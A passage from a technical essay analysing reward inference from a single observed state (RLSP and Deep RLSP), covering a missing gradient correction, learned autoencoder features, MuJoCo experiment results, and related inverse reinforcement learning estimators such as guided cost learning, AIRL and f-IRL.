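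But the RLSP gradient doesn't average over next states drawn in this way. It averages over pasts that end in $s_0$, and in those pasts the next states that made $s_0$ more likely are overrepresented. Let $L(s')$ be the probability of ending in $s_0$ from $s'$ under the current policy. Among pasts that end in $s_0$ and pass through $s_t$ and $a_t$, the next state is $s'$ with probability proportional to $P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)\,L(s')$. Averaging the correction with these probabilities gives

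$$-\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(F_{t+1}(s'),\, L(s')\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[L(s')\big]},$$

where the covariance and the expectation are over next states drawn forwards. The covariance is positive if the next states that lead to more of a feature also make $s_0$ more likely. It is zero if chance has no influence on the feature or none on the probability of reaching $s_0$. Otherwise, dropping the correction leaves an error in the gradient. The next states that make $s_0$ likely usually also lead to more of whatever $s_0$ contains, so the error tends to favor the features of the observed state.

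Shah and colleagues had already pointed out in 2019 that the correction vanishes over many demonstrations but not necessarily for a single trajectory. Simulating more pasts does not replace having more demonstrations, because every simulated past ends in the same $s_0$.

### Sun or rain

The smallest example has one step. Whatever Alice does, the next day is sunny or rainy with equal probability. The only feature is 1 when it is sunny and 0 otherwise, and it is 0 in the starting state. The robot observes sun on the second day.

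The probability of sun is 0.5 for every value of $\theta$, so the observation provides no evidence about what Alice wants and the true gradient is zero. In the three-part formula, the observed count is 1 and the expected count from the start is 0.5, so the first two parts give 0.5. The correction is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the total is also zero.

Without the correction, the gradient estimate is 0.5, so Alice appears to want sun. Had it rained, the estimate would have been −0.5 and she would have appeared to want rain. The error doesn't shrink as the weight grows, because Alice's policy doesn't affect the weather and the forward average stays at 0.5. Without a prior, gradient ascent would therefore raise the weight forever. With a standard normal prior the weight stops at 0.5, and with a prior standard deviation of 10 it stops at 50, although the correct weight is 0. An intact vase after one step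 gave weights of −0.40 and −3.4 with the same two priors, so the false preference for sun comes out stronger than the real dislike of broken vases.

The error is larger for rarer events. If the observed event had probability $p$ whatever Alice did, the estimate is $1 - p$. A hailstorm with a one in a hundred chance would give 0.99, almost twice the error for an ordinary sunny day.

In these examples the estimator infers a preference without evidence, but it can also reverse a real one. Suppose Alice has a cat and a vase, and can leave the vase on the table, where the cat will break it with probability 0.5, or put it on a high shelf, where the probability is 0.1. The robot finds the vase in pieces under the shelf, so Alice evidently took care. She accepted a risk of 0.1 when the average for her two options was 0.3, so the exact gradient at $\theta = 0$ is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. The backward-minus-forward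 estimator subtracts that average from the observed outcome, one broken vase, and returns 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. With a standard normal prior, the weight on broken vases ends at about +0.67 instead of −0.19, which would give the robot a reason to move the next vase from the shelf to the table.

All of this follows directly from the published equations, but there seems to be no published discussion of it. The method already includes one remedy, which is to use several observed states. Simulating several pasts does not help. If the robot looks on many independent days, about half are rainy, and the errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. More generally, at Alice's true weights, the pasts of many independently observed states have the same distribution as trajectories drawn forwards. The corrections then average to zero, so the expected update is still zero at the true weights. This averaging is not possible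 with a single observed state, the case for which RLSP was invented.

### How much it matters in practice

The error probably had little effect on the published results. Lindner and colleagues ran their main experiments in MuJoCo, an almost deterministic physics simulator, so the correction would have been close to zero.

The gridworlds, where Deep RLSP behaved as well as exact RLSP, are also a weak test. As Shah and colleagues describe them, the vase, train and battery worlds involve no chance. The correction would not be zero in the apple world if its trees grow apples at random, but the comparison was of the robot's behavior, which a wrong weight can leave unchanged. For example, a robot that believes Alice wants sun will act like one that doesn't, because it can't change the weather. The mistake becomes harmful when the robot can control something that was partly a matter of luck for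 Alice, as with the vase and the cat.

Homes have many sources of chance, because anything a model doesn't track is random to it, such as a cat, a delivery, a draft from the window or a visiting child. Lindner and Shah hope to use the method for safety constraints such as not breaking vases, and vases in homes often break by accident.

### What it would take to put the term back

To restore the correction, the program would need to run extra simulations at every step of every simulated past. It would set the simulator to $s_t$, take the action $a_t$ again, and sample a new next state. It would then run the policy to time 0 from both this new state and the next state in the simulated past, to estimate the expected feature count from each.

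With one run of each kind per step, this adds $T^2$ simulator steps to each past, compared with $T$ for the forward run the estimator already needs. At $T = 10$ and 200 pasts, an update would need 22,000 steps instead of 2,000. This is feasible in a fast simulator, and the program could skip any step where repeating the action always gives the same result. A neural network could also learn to predict $F$, much as other networks learn to predict future reward, but it would need retraining whenever the policy changed.

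The restored term would be noisy because it is a difference between two random runs, and later chance events could hide the effect of the one at the step being corrected. *Look Back* (2026) addresses a similar problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program compares alternative actions by simulating what follows each. Chance can hide an action's effect if the simulations are independent, so the method makes the alternatives share the randomness of the original trajectory. The two runs here could likewise share their randomness after the step being corrected. A storm that breaks a window in one run would then break it in the other too, and the broken window would cancel out of the difference.

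### The other errors

Even in a deterministic world, where the missing correction is zero, the estimator differs from the exact gradient in four ways.

The forward policy may not have finished training. Deep RLSP trains it with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that rewards a policy for some randomness as well as for success and so suits the Boltzmann-rational model. But the derivation of the gradient assumes that the policy is the best one for the current weights. If the policy is worse than that, its lack of skill has the same effect on the estimate as weights that are too small, so the weights keep increasing. Suppose that in the ten rooms with one broken vase, training always stops early, and the policy behaves as if every weight were half its real size. The forward runs then match the observations only when the weight reaches −4.4, twice the correct value. Training the policy for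 longer would help, but simulating more trajectories would only measure the half-trained policy's behavior more precisely.

Deep RLSP also uses a stationary policy, which acts the same way in a given state at any time. In the exact model, Alice plans only until the robot looks, so she becomes careless towards the end. With a weight of −1 on broken vases, she breaks an intact vase with probability 0.01 when she has ten steps to go and 0.27 at her last step. No stationary policy can reproduce both probabilities, however many samples are used. A stationary policy may still model Alice better, since real people continue to care about their vases after a robot arrives.

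However, it creates an inconsistency, because the stationary policy plans beyond time 0 but the estimator stops counting features there. In the earlier flour-and-eggs example, the policy can represent Alice's plan to bake, but the cake appears in neither set of trajectories, so the gradient still can't reflect that she wants it. A more consistent estimator would continue both sets past time 0, one from $s_0$ and the other from where the forward runs ended, and would then include the cake's features in the count.

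The inverse models are a third source of error. Simulating more pasts only gives a more exact average over the wrong pasts, but better training data or a better network would help. Because the forward runs start where the simulated pasts begin, a mistake about that starting state partly cancels, but a mistake between it and the observed state does not. Suppose the inverse dynamics network is given an intact vase and wrongly predicts that it was broken one step earlier, although Alice left it alone. The simulated past has one broken state, and a forward run from the same start has two, because a broken vase stays broken. The estimate is 1 − 2 = −1, the same as if Alice had mended the vase.

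The transition correction would remove this error even though the world is deterministic. Running Alice's action in the simulator leaves the vase broken, for an expected count of 1, while the predicted next state has a count of 0. The correction is therefore +1, which brings the total to zero. The correction would not make the past any more plausible, but Alice would no longer get credit for a change that her action could not have caused. Since learned inverse models are never exact, correcting such errors may be a better reason to restore the term in robot simulations than accounting for the simulations' slight randomness.

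The last error comes from using a finite number of trajectories, and it is the only one of the four that more samples would fix. It is small at the start: for the one-step vase at $\theta = 0$, the true gradient is −0.5 and the standard error with 200 forward runs is about 0.035. Halving that error would take 800 runs. Noise matters more as the difference between the two sets of trajectories shrinks. At $\theta = -5$, the forward policy breaks the vase only about once in 150 runs, so roughly a quarter of all batches of 200 contain no broken vase and give a gradient of exactly zero. A learning rate of 0.01 limits the effect of this noise because many estimates average out before the weights move far.

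## Learned features and the results on simulated robots

The backward-minus-forward estimator compares feature counts, so it can only infer preferences about things that the features describe. In the gridworlds, Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand to describe broken vases, carpets and doors. Such a list is hard to write for a simulated robot and harder for a kitchen. Deep learning researchers usually train a neural network to map states directly to rewards instead, but Lindner and colleagues decided against this because they had only one observed state to train it on.

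### Why one state cannot train a reward network

The mathematics would allow it. For a reward network $r_\theta$, the gradient of the reward takes the place of the features:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(\hat s_t)\Big].$$

To see what goes wrong, suppose the network can set the reward of every state separately, like a table. Each update then changes a state's reward in proportion to how often the simulated pasts visit that state minus how often the forward runs do. All 200 simulated pasts end in $s_0$, so if the forward runs hardly ever land exactly there, the gradient for $s_0$ is about +1. An earlier state that occurs in only one of the pasts has a gradient of at most 1/200, or 0.005. After a few updates, the reward is a spike at $s_0$ with almost nothing around it.

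This is the degenerate reward from the earlier sections, and simulating more pasts doesn't help, because they all end in $s_0$ too. A real network would spread the high reward to states similar to $s_0$, since similar inputs tend to give similar outputs. But how it spreads would depend on the network's architecture and initial weights, and there is no reason for it to follow what Alice cares about.

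Suppose the observed state $s_0$ includes an intact vase and a clock that reads 14:07. From a thousand observed states, a network could learn that the clock reading varies and the vase is always whole. It can't learn this from one state, so it needs another source of information to determine that the number of broken vases is a sensible thing to have preferences about and whether the clock reads 14:07 is not.

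### An autoencoder supplies the features

Lindner and colleagues get the features from data that contain no human behavior at all. They run a random policy 100 times and train a variational autoencoder on the states it visits. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: the encoder turns a state into a list of numbers, called latents, and the decoder tries to rebuild the state from them. The variational kind adds some noise to the latents and penalizes them for straying from a standard normal distribution. The loss is

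$$\text{reconstruction error} + c \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the encoder's distribution over latents $z$ and KL measures its distance from the standard normal. The encoder then supplies the features $\phi(s)$, 30 numbers for each state, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Deep RLSP therefore has only 30 reward parameters to infer, and a weighted sum of smooth features can't easily form a spike at one state.

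The standard autoencoder has $c = 1$, but Lindner and colleagues used 0.001, which greatly improved the reconstructions. They suspect the usual penalty is too strong here because there are more latents than inputs, whereas an autoencoder normally compresses its input. The standard simulated cheetah has 17 readings, the hopper 11 and the pendulum 4.

The extra latents are useful because a reward that is linear in the pole's angle can favor leaning left or right, but never standing upright, which is in the middle. A nonlinear feature, such as the height of the pole's tip, would let the reward favor standing upright, and an encoder may happen to produce a similar feature.

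But because the encoder had room for every reading, it never had to discard any information, and selecting what to discard is the difficult part of learning features. An autoencoder that compresses a camera image of many thousands of pixels into 30 numbers keeps whatever most reduces the reconstruction error, so it may preserve a large poster and lose a small vase. In their blog post, Lindner and colleagues expect that such simple representation learning won't be enough for much bigger environments or real robots.

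The features also depend on what happens in the random rollouts. If nothing ever breaks in them, training does not push the encoder to represent breakage, and no later update of the 30 weights can express a preference about it. The cheetah has a milder version of this problem. Its true reward is roughly its speed, so the trained policy that Lindner and colleagues sampled from, which scores 13,236 over 1,000 steps, runs at about 13 meters per second, while a cheetah that acts at random hardly moves. The encoder must therefore represent fast running after training on small movements, and in these tests it evidently extrapolated well enough.

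The expert rollouts that Lindner and colleagues added for the pendulum gave both the features and the inverse model information about the task. The initial data consist largely of falling and balanced states, and the networks trained on them represent this distinction, which the reward depends on.

In the gridworlds, Lindner and colleagues used the hand-written features rather than trying to learn features. They point out that the two doors in the vase room are just particular squares, and nothing in the data would lead an autoencoder to distinguish them from the others. As a result, no published experiment combines learned features with the kind of preference that motivated the approach, such as leaving a vase alone.

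Two more ambitious designs failed. The first was a recurrent state-space model, a network that learns latent states and their dynamics together and keeps a memory of earlier observations. It would have replaced both the autoencoder and the simulator, and suited worlds that the robot sees only in part. Lindner and colleagues found such models too brittle. Deep RLSP learned rewards and policies that worked inside the model but not in the actual environment. The learned forward model mentioned earlier failed in the same way. Policy training tends to exploit errors in a model, and here the reward estimate adapts to the same errors because it is compared with forward runs from that model. Latent world models have become much more reliable since 2021, but nobody seems to have tried Deep RLSP inside a newer one.

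### Running, hopping and balancing a pole

The tasks in the main experiments were to balance the pendulum, to make the cheetah run forward or backward, and to make a one-legged hopper move forward. For each task, Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward with Soft Actor-Critic and gave Deep RLSP nothing but 1, 10 or 50 states from that policy's rollouts. They then trained a policy on the inferred reward for much longer than during the inference, and scored it on the true reward. They ran everything with three random seeds.

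The task in these tests is imitation, so the inferred reward's preference for the observed state, which Shah calls a "status quo bias", is not a disadvantage here.

The comparison method was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's, and rewards the learner for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. For each state that Deep RLSP received, GAIL received a full transition (the state, the action taken in it and the next state).

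Lindner and colleagues also tested a much simpler reward that uses the same autoencoder but simulates no past. It gives a state more points the more its features resemble those of $s_0$:

$$r(s) = \frac{\phi(s_0)^\top \phi(s)}{\lVert \phi(s_0) \rVert}.$$

With several observed states, it averages over them. The table gives the mean true reward over three seeds, with standard errors in parentheses.

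| Task | Policy trained on true reward | Observed states | Deep RLSP | Similarity to $s_0$ | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 1 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 (0) |
| | | 50 | 339 (331) | 6 (4) | 1,000 (0) |
| Cheetah, forward | 13,236 | 1 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | −288 (55) |
| | | 50 | 6,078 (589) | 4,504 (2,970) | −54 (295) |
| Cheetah, backward | 13,361 | 1 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | −335 (46) |
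| | | 50 | 7,588 (171) | 11,616 (178) | 2,113 (1,015) |
| Hopper, episode ends on falling | 3,274 | 1 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | 991 (9) |
| | | 50 | 72 (1) | 65 (36) | 501 (227) |
| Hopper, penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | 990 (9) |
| | | 50 | 1,667 (737) | 2,078 (581) | 508 (259) |

From one state, Deep RLSP recovered about a third of the trained policy's score on the forward cheetah task and a little over two fifths on the backward one. Both scores are well below expert level, but the cheetah clearly runs in the right direction. The pendulum mean of 303 is consistent with one success in three runs, as are the means for ten and fifty states.

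GAIL's perfect pendulum score is less impressive than it looks because the episode ends when the pole falls, so a policy that earns any constant positive reward per step will learn to keep the pole up. On the cheetah, where the episode doesn't end early, GAIL mostly scored about as well as random actions. Its discriminator is a neural network trained on a few examples, so it can degenerate in the same way as a directly trained reward network, by learning to recognize one exact transition and reject everything else. The cheetah scores are therefore some indirect evidence for the argument about single states, but one would also expect such scores from using GAIL outside its intended range, since people normally give it whole demonstrations.

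The hopper has two sets of rows because the first evaluation was misleading. Lindner and colleagues noticed that Deep RLSP's policies looked acceptable on video but scored very poorly. The policies hopped but often fell, which ends the episode in the standard environment. GAIL's policies stood still or fell over slowly. The hopper earns one point for each step it stays up, plus a reward for speed, so standing still for all 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points. GAIL scored 991 from one state.

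Lindner and colleagues then scored the same policies in a version that deducts points for a fall but lets the episode continue. With one state, Deep RLSP's score rose from 68 to 1,850, while GAIL's stayed at 990. The second score better indicates whether a policy has learned to hop, but the first also has some merit, since a hopper that keeps falling over would be of little use.

### The similarity reward does as well or better

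On the backward cheetah, the similarity reward scored 12,443 from a single state, 93% of the score of the policy trained on the true reward. Deep RLSP, which uses inverse models and repeated policy training, scored 5,730. These results come from only three seeds, but the gap also appeared with more states. With ten states, the scores were 12,829 (standard error 651) and 7,917 (249), a difference of about seven standard errors, and with fifty states the difference was even more standard errors. On the forward cheetah and the hopper, the differences were within the noise. Lindner and colleagues call the result surprising and conclude that a single state specifies the running task very well, even without information about the dynamics beyond what the features contain.

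The reason is probably that a MuJoCo state includes velocities as well as positions, which Lindner and colleagues note in their blog post makes the task easier than it sounds. Unlike a photograph, a single state of a running cheetah effectively contains its speed and direction.

The form of the similarity reward also helps, because the reward can keep increasing beyond its value at $s_0$. If one feature were the cheetah's speed and $s_0$ had a speed of 10, the reward would grow in proportion to speed, and a cheetah running at 12 would earn more than one running at 10. Overshooting the observed state is right when the true reward is also for going faster. In that case, simulating the past adds nothing, and errors in the inverse models can only make the estimate worse. But no experiment separates those errors from the effect of unfinished policy training, so the cause of Deep RLSP's lower score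 remains a guess.

The same arithmetic would explain why the similarity reward fails on the pendulum. A balanced pole has an angle and a speed close to zero. If the pole in $s_0$ leans one hundredth of a degree to the right, a reward for going further in that direction rewards falling. The learned features are not simply angles and speeds, but the mean score of 6 out of 1,000 matches what such a reward would produce.

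Lindner and colleagues also tried rewarding similarity to whichever of several observed states was closest to the robot's current state, instead of averaging. This scored below zero on both cheetah tasks, with either ten or fifty observed states. Averaging may help because a running animal's legs are in a different position in every snapshot while its speed stays about the same, so the average preserves the speed and blurs the rest. A policy rewarded only for its closest match may earn that reward by imitating one easy pose.

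### Where simulating the past mattered

In several of the gridworlds, Deep RLSP succeeds and the similarity reward fails when both use the hand-written features. One likely reason is that the similarity reward gives a weight of zero to anything absent from $s_0$. If the vase is intact in $s_0$, the count of broken vases is 0, so broken vases get a weight of 0 and the robot isn't penalized for breaking one on its way to the purple door. Assigning a negative weight requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and Deep RLSP's forward runs provide it.

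If $s_0$ contains a dusty vase and the features include dust, a reward for similarity to $s_0$ also rewards dust, even though dust gathers without any effort. Deep RLSP avoids this because dust gathers in both the backward and forward trajectories and cancels out of the difference between them. The simulated past is therefore needed when the present state doesn't show by itself which of its features took effort. A sprinting cheetah is an unusually poor example of this, because its state already shows that the sprinting took effort.

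The other evidence comes from skills that are hard to describe with a reward function. Lindner and colleagues trained the cheetah with DADS (Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills), an algorithm that finds distinct behaviors without any reward. They kept the only two skills that were not some form of running. In one the cheetah moves forward in big leaps, and in the other it creeps forward balanced on its front leg. As before, they sampled states from each skill and gave them to Deep RLSP.

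No true reward exists for these skills, so the imitations can't be scored against one. Lindner and colleagues tried to measure similarity by how quickly a discriminator network could learn to tell the original skill from the imitation, but the results were inconclusive, so they judged similarity by watching videos. None of the policies trained on the similarity rewards resembled the original skills, while the Deep RLSP policies came close. The comparison with GAIL was less clear.

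Deep RLSP learned the broad outline of the balancing skill from a single state. Lindner and colleagues write in their blog post that the cheetah doesn't seem particularly good at balancing and that its head sometimes touches the ground.

The balancing result is the most interesting of the robot results, because holding the pose depends on what the cheetah did before, and a reward for "more of the same" would tip it over. It is also the weakest in method, because it covers only two skills on one robot and the people who judged the videos had designed the algorithm. Lindner and colleagues published the videos, so anyone can check their impression.

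### Optimizing the skill rewards made the behavior worse

The videos show balancing and jumping policies that Deep RLSP trained while it was still changing the reward. For the running tasks, Lindner and colleagues instead scored policies they trained afterwards on the final reward. They would have preferred to score the policies trained during inference, because a policy can exploit flaws in a learned reward, but fully training those policies at every step would have taken too much computation.

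Policies trained strongly on the inferred skill rewards behaved worse than the policies learned while the reward was being inferred. So the final reward does not describe balancing or jumping well. Part of what the robot had learned was in the earlier policy and its training history, and a new policy trained from the reward alone did not acquire it.

This is unsurprising because each update only compares the simulated pasts with what the current policy does. If the policy has never tried some absurd way of collecting reward, the forward runs don't contain it and no update discourages it, so a policy trained for longer may find it.

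Unfinished training also distorts the weights. In the previous section's ten rooms, it doubled the weight on broken vases to −4.4. A fully trained policy with that weight would break the vase only about 1% of the time, instead of the observed 10%. Extra care with vases is harmless, but a cheetah that should lean forward just enough to balance on one leg could fall if the weight on leaning forward were doubled.

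This limits what the skill experiments show about *reward* inference. The policy is enough for copying a behavior with the same body. But a household robot must plan with the inferred reward, and in these two cases planning harder with that reward gave worse results. The running rewards did better under the same test, probably because there is no point at which the robot should stop going faster.

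### Later tests

There seems to be no published replication of the Deep RLSP experiments, and no later paper that uses the method as a baseline. The authors released their code, HumanCompatibleAI's *deep-rlsp* (2021), but as of May 2025 it had not changed since May 4, 2021, the day after the paper's last revision. An index of open-source projects lists six copies made by other users, which may have led to unpublished tests.

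Chandra and colleagues, whose backward path sampling is the closest later work, discuss Deep RLSP but do not run it. The robot results therefore still depend on three seeds per setting and videos from one research group.

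## Estimators that use many observed states

A reward network can learn from many observed states, but not from one, that an intact vase matters more than a clock reading of 14:07. Suppose a robot has seen a thousand rooms at random times of day, all with an intact vase, while its current policy breaks the vase half the time. Intact vases are then 50 percentage points more common in the observations than in the policy's runs, while the frequency of a clock reading such as 14:07 differs by only about 0.1 percentage points. A gradient based on these differences will raise the reward for intact vases and hardly change the reward for 14:07, even if no engineer has specified that vases matter.

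### The reward-gradient difference

For a reward network $r_\theta$, the log-likelihood of a person's demonstrations has the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{person}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big].$$

The second average is taken over trajectories of the Boltzmann-rational policy for the current reward. Each update raises the reward of states that the person visits more often than the policy does, and lowers the reward of states that the person visits less often. Gleave and Toyer derive this gradient with the same recursion that gives the exact RLSP gradient. The transition correction averages to zero because they take the expectation over the whole distribution of demonstrations.

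If the reward depends only on the state, the order of the states doesn't matter. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, rewrite the gradient in terms of $\rho_{\text{obs}}$, the state distribution of the observations, and $\rho_\theta$, the state distribution of the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = T\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\text{obs}}}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s)\big]\Big).$$

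Snapshots of the states are therefore enough, in any order and without actions, but they have to represent the whole period. A thousand snapshots taken only when Alice is at her front door would overstate how much time she spends there.

The first average is easy to estimate from the snapshots. The second requires a policy for the current reward, and according to Gleave and Toyer, training one from scratch after every update would take an enormous amount of computation.

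### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated the second average from trajectories of a different policy, the sampler, and corrected for the difference with importance weights. In a deterministic world with a fixed start, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward. If the sampler produces trajectory $\tau_j$ with probability $q(\tau_j)$, then

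$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big] \approx \frac{\sum_j w_j \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_{t,j})}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Suppose there are two routes with total rewards of 1 and 0, and the sampler takes each half the time. The weights are $2e$ (about 5.4) and 2. Normalized, they are 0.73 and 0.27, the probabilities with which a Boltzmann-rational person would take the two routes.

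The estimate becomes unreliable if the sampler rarely finds good routes, because a few lucky samples then carry nearly all the weight. Finn and colleagues therefore train the sampler a little on the current reward after each update. The sampler doesn't have to finish training, because the weights correct for the remaining difference.

Finn and colleagues also add the demonstrations to the samples. Without them, the network could keep raising the reward of the demonstrations with no nearby sample to raise the estimate of the second average, and in practice the objective often became unbounded. Adding the demonstrations requires knowing how likely the person was to produce each one. This probability is unknown, so they approximate it by fitting a Gaussian to the demonstrations.

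The method worked on a physical PR2 robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations that people gave by guiding its arm. The robot placed a plate in a dish rack in 100% of trials, against 0% for an earlier method whose sampler did not adapt. It poured almonds into a cup in 84.7% of trials, against 10% for the earlier method. But a new pouring policy trained on the final reward alone succeeded only 34% of the time. Deep RLSP had the same weakness on balancing and jumping, where the policy it produced during learning was better than the reward it learned. Finn and colleagues explain that their learned rewards describe good behavior only near the demonstrations.

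More data did not remove the need for good features either. For the pouring task, an autoencoder turned camera images into the positions of a few visual features. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn a reward directly from pixels, but found the problem too underdetermined.

### Replacing the weights with a classifier

*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) links guided cost learning to a contest between a policy and a classifier. The classifier receives a trajectory and estimates the probability that it is a demonstration. With equal numbers of each kind, the best possible estimate is

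$$D(\tau) = \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{demo}}(\tau) + p_{\text{policy}}(\tau)}.$$

The policy's probabilities are known, so they can be built into the classifier. If $p_{\text{demo}}$ is also written as $e^{R(\tau)}/Z$, the classifier has only the reward and the constant $Z$ left to learn, so training the classifier trains the reward.

Whole trajectories are hard to classify in this way because their probability ratio is a product over steps. A 10% error at each of 50 steps compounds to a factor of about 117. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, classifies single steps instead. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) explains that AIRL splits the classifier's output into a reward term and a shaping term, so that an engineer can optimize the reward again under different dynamics. GAIL, the comparison method in the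 Deep RLSP experiments, uses an ordinary classifier and aims only to match the demonstrated behavior. When it succeeds, the best classifier outputs one half everywhere, so its output is useless as a reward for training another policy.

### Matching the state distribution

Ni and colleagues also use a classifier, but only to measure how the two state distributions differ. Their method, f-IRL, adjusts a separate reward network to make the distributions match, which requires knowing how a change in the reward changes the policy's state distribution.

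Write $G(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)$ for the summed reward gradients of a trajectory, and $\eta_\tau(s)$ for the number of its $T$ states that equal $s$. The starting state doesn't count, since the policy can't influence it. Differentiating $p_\theta(\tau) = e^{R(\tau)}/Z$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau) = p_\theta(\tau)\,\big(G(\tau) - \mathbb{E}[G]\big).$$

The state distribution is the expected number of visits divided by $T$, so

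$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho_\theta(s) = \frac{1}{T}\operatorname{Cov}_\tau\big(\eta_\tau(s),\, G(\tau)\big).$$

For example, raising the reward for carpet makes the hallway more common if the walks with the most carpet also spend the most time in the hallway.

The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the policy's distribution accounts for the observations:

$$D = \sum_s \rho_{\text{obs}}(s)\, \ln\frac{\rho_{\text{obs}}(s)}{\rho_\theta(s)}.$$

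Its derivative with respect to $\rho_\theta(s)$ is $-u(s)$, where $u(s) = \rho_{\text{obs}}(s)/\rho_\theta(s)$ is the density ratio. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta D = -\frac{1}{T}\operatorname{Cov}_\tau\Big(\sum_t u(s_t),\; \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big).$$

Gradient descent on $D$ therefore raises the rewards the policy collects on trajectories through under-visited states. Other measures of difference change only the first sum. The reverse divergence, which swaps the two distributions, replaces $-u$ with $1 - \ln u$, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence replaces $-u$ with $-\ln(1+u)$.

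Ni and colleagues estimate the ratios with a classifier trained to tell observed states from the policy's states. If $D_\omega(s)$ is the classifier's estimated probability that $s$ is an observed state, the ratio is $D_\omega(s)/(1-D_\omega(s))$. Small errors matter when the classifier is nearly certain, because an output of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99 and an output of 0.995 gives 199. The classifier also has to be updated as the policy changes. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses f-IRL as a baseline, trains the classifier for 1,200 steps before each step of the reward network.

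It is less clear what the adversarial methods minimize. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists AIRL under the reverse divergence, but Ni and colleagues argued in 2020 that AIRL doesn't minimize it. If AIRL's classifier were perfect, the part meant to be the reward would depend on the current policy, so it could not be a fixed reward.

### One choice, worked through

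Suppose Alice makes one choice between A and B, and the reward is $\theta$ for A and 0 for B. She is at A in 80% of the observed states. At $\theta = 0$ the policy chooses each option half the time, so the ratios of observed frequency to policy frequency are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. A perfect classifier would output 0.615 at A and 0.286 at B, which give the same ratios.

The reward gradient is 1 at A and 0 at B. It averages 0.5, the ratio averages 1, and their product averages 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. The covariance is therefore 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3, and the gradient of the forward divergence is −0.3. Gradient descent raises $\theta$ until the policy chooses A 80% of the time, at $\theta = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. At $\theta = 0$ the gradient is −0.35 for the reverse divergence and −0.15 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but all three gradients are zero at $\theta = \ln 4$, where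 both ratios are 1. The choice of divergence affects the final answer only if no reward can make the policy match the observations exactly.

The ordinary reward-gradient difference also gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 here, but over several steps it and the f-IRL gradient can have opposite signs. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that the two gradients are proportional in general, so that f-IRL with the forward divergence is maximum likelihood in another form, but their proof has a gap. The reward-gradient difference is $T$ times the covariance of $u(s)$ and $\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s)$ over all the policy's states. Part of that covariance comes from differences between trajectories, and the rest comes from differences between states of the same trajectory. The f-IRL gradient contains only the part between trajectories,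 which is the whole covariance when there is a single step.

For example, suppose Alice first enters the kitchen or the study. From the kitchen she can stay or go to the study, and from the study she can only go to the garden. The only reward is $\theta$ for being in the study. At $\theta = 0$, the policy gives each of the three possible walks a probability of $1/3$.

| Walk | Alice | Policy at $\theta = 0$ |
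|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, kitchen | 30% | 33% |
| Kitchen, study | 60% | 33% |
| Study, garden | 10% | 33% |

Alice visits the study 0.70 times per walk and the policy visits it 0.67 times, so the reward-gradient difference is +0.03, which raises $\theta$. But f-IRL would lower $\theta$, because the forward divergence it minimizes has a gradient of +0.07. A higher reward for the study would make the policy stay in the kitchen less often and visit the garden more often. This would move the policy further from Alice in both rooms, because she already spends more time in the kitchen than the policy does and much less in the garden. With a richer reward that lets the policy match Alice exactly, both gradients would be zero at the match.

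### The link with a single observed state

Apart from a constant, the forward divergence is minus the average of $\ln \rho_\theta(s)$ over the observed states. Minimizing it therefore maximizes the average log-probability of individual observed states, which is the aim of RLSP with one state. For a single state $s$, the derivation above gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ln \rho_\theta(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\eta_\tau(s)\,G(\tau)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\eta_\tau(s)\big]} - \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[G(\tau)\big].$$

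The first term averages the reward gradients over trajectories that pass through $s$, counting each trajectory once per visit. The second term averages them over all trajectories. RLSP similarly compares pasts that lead to the observed state with what the current policy would typically do.

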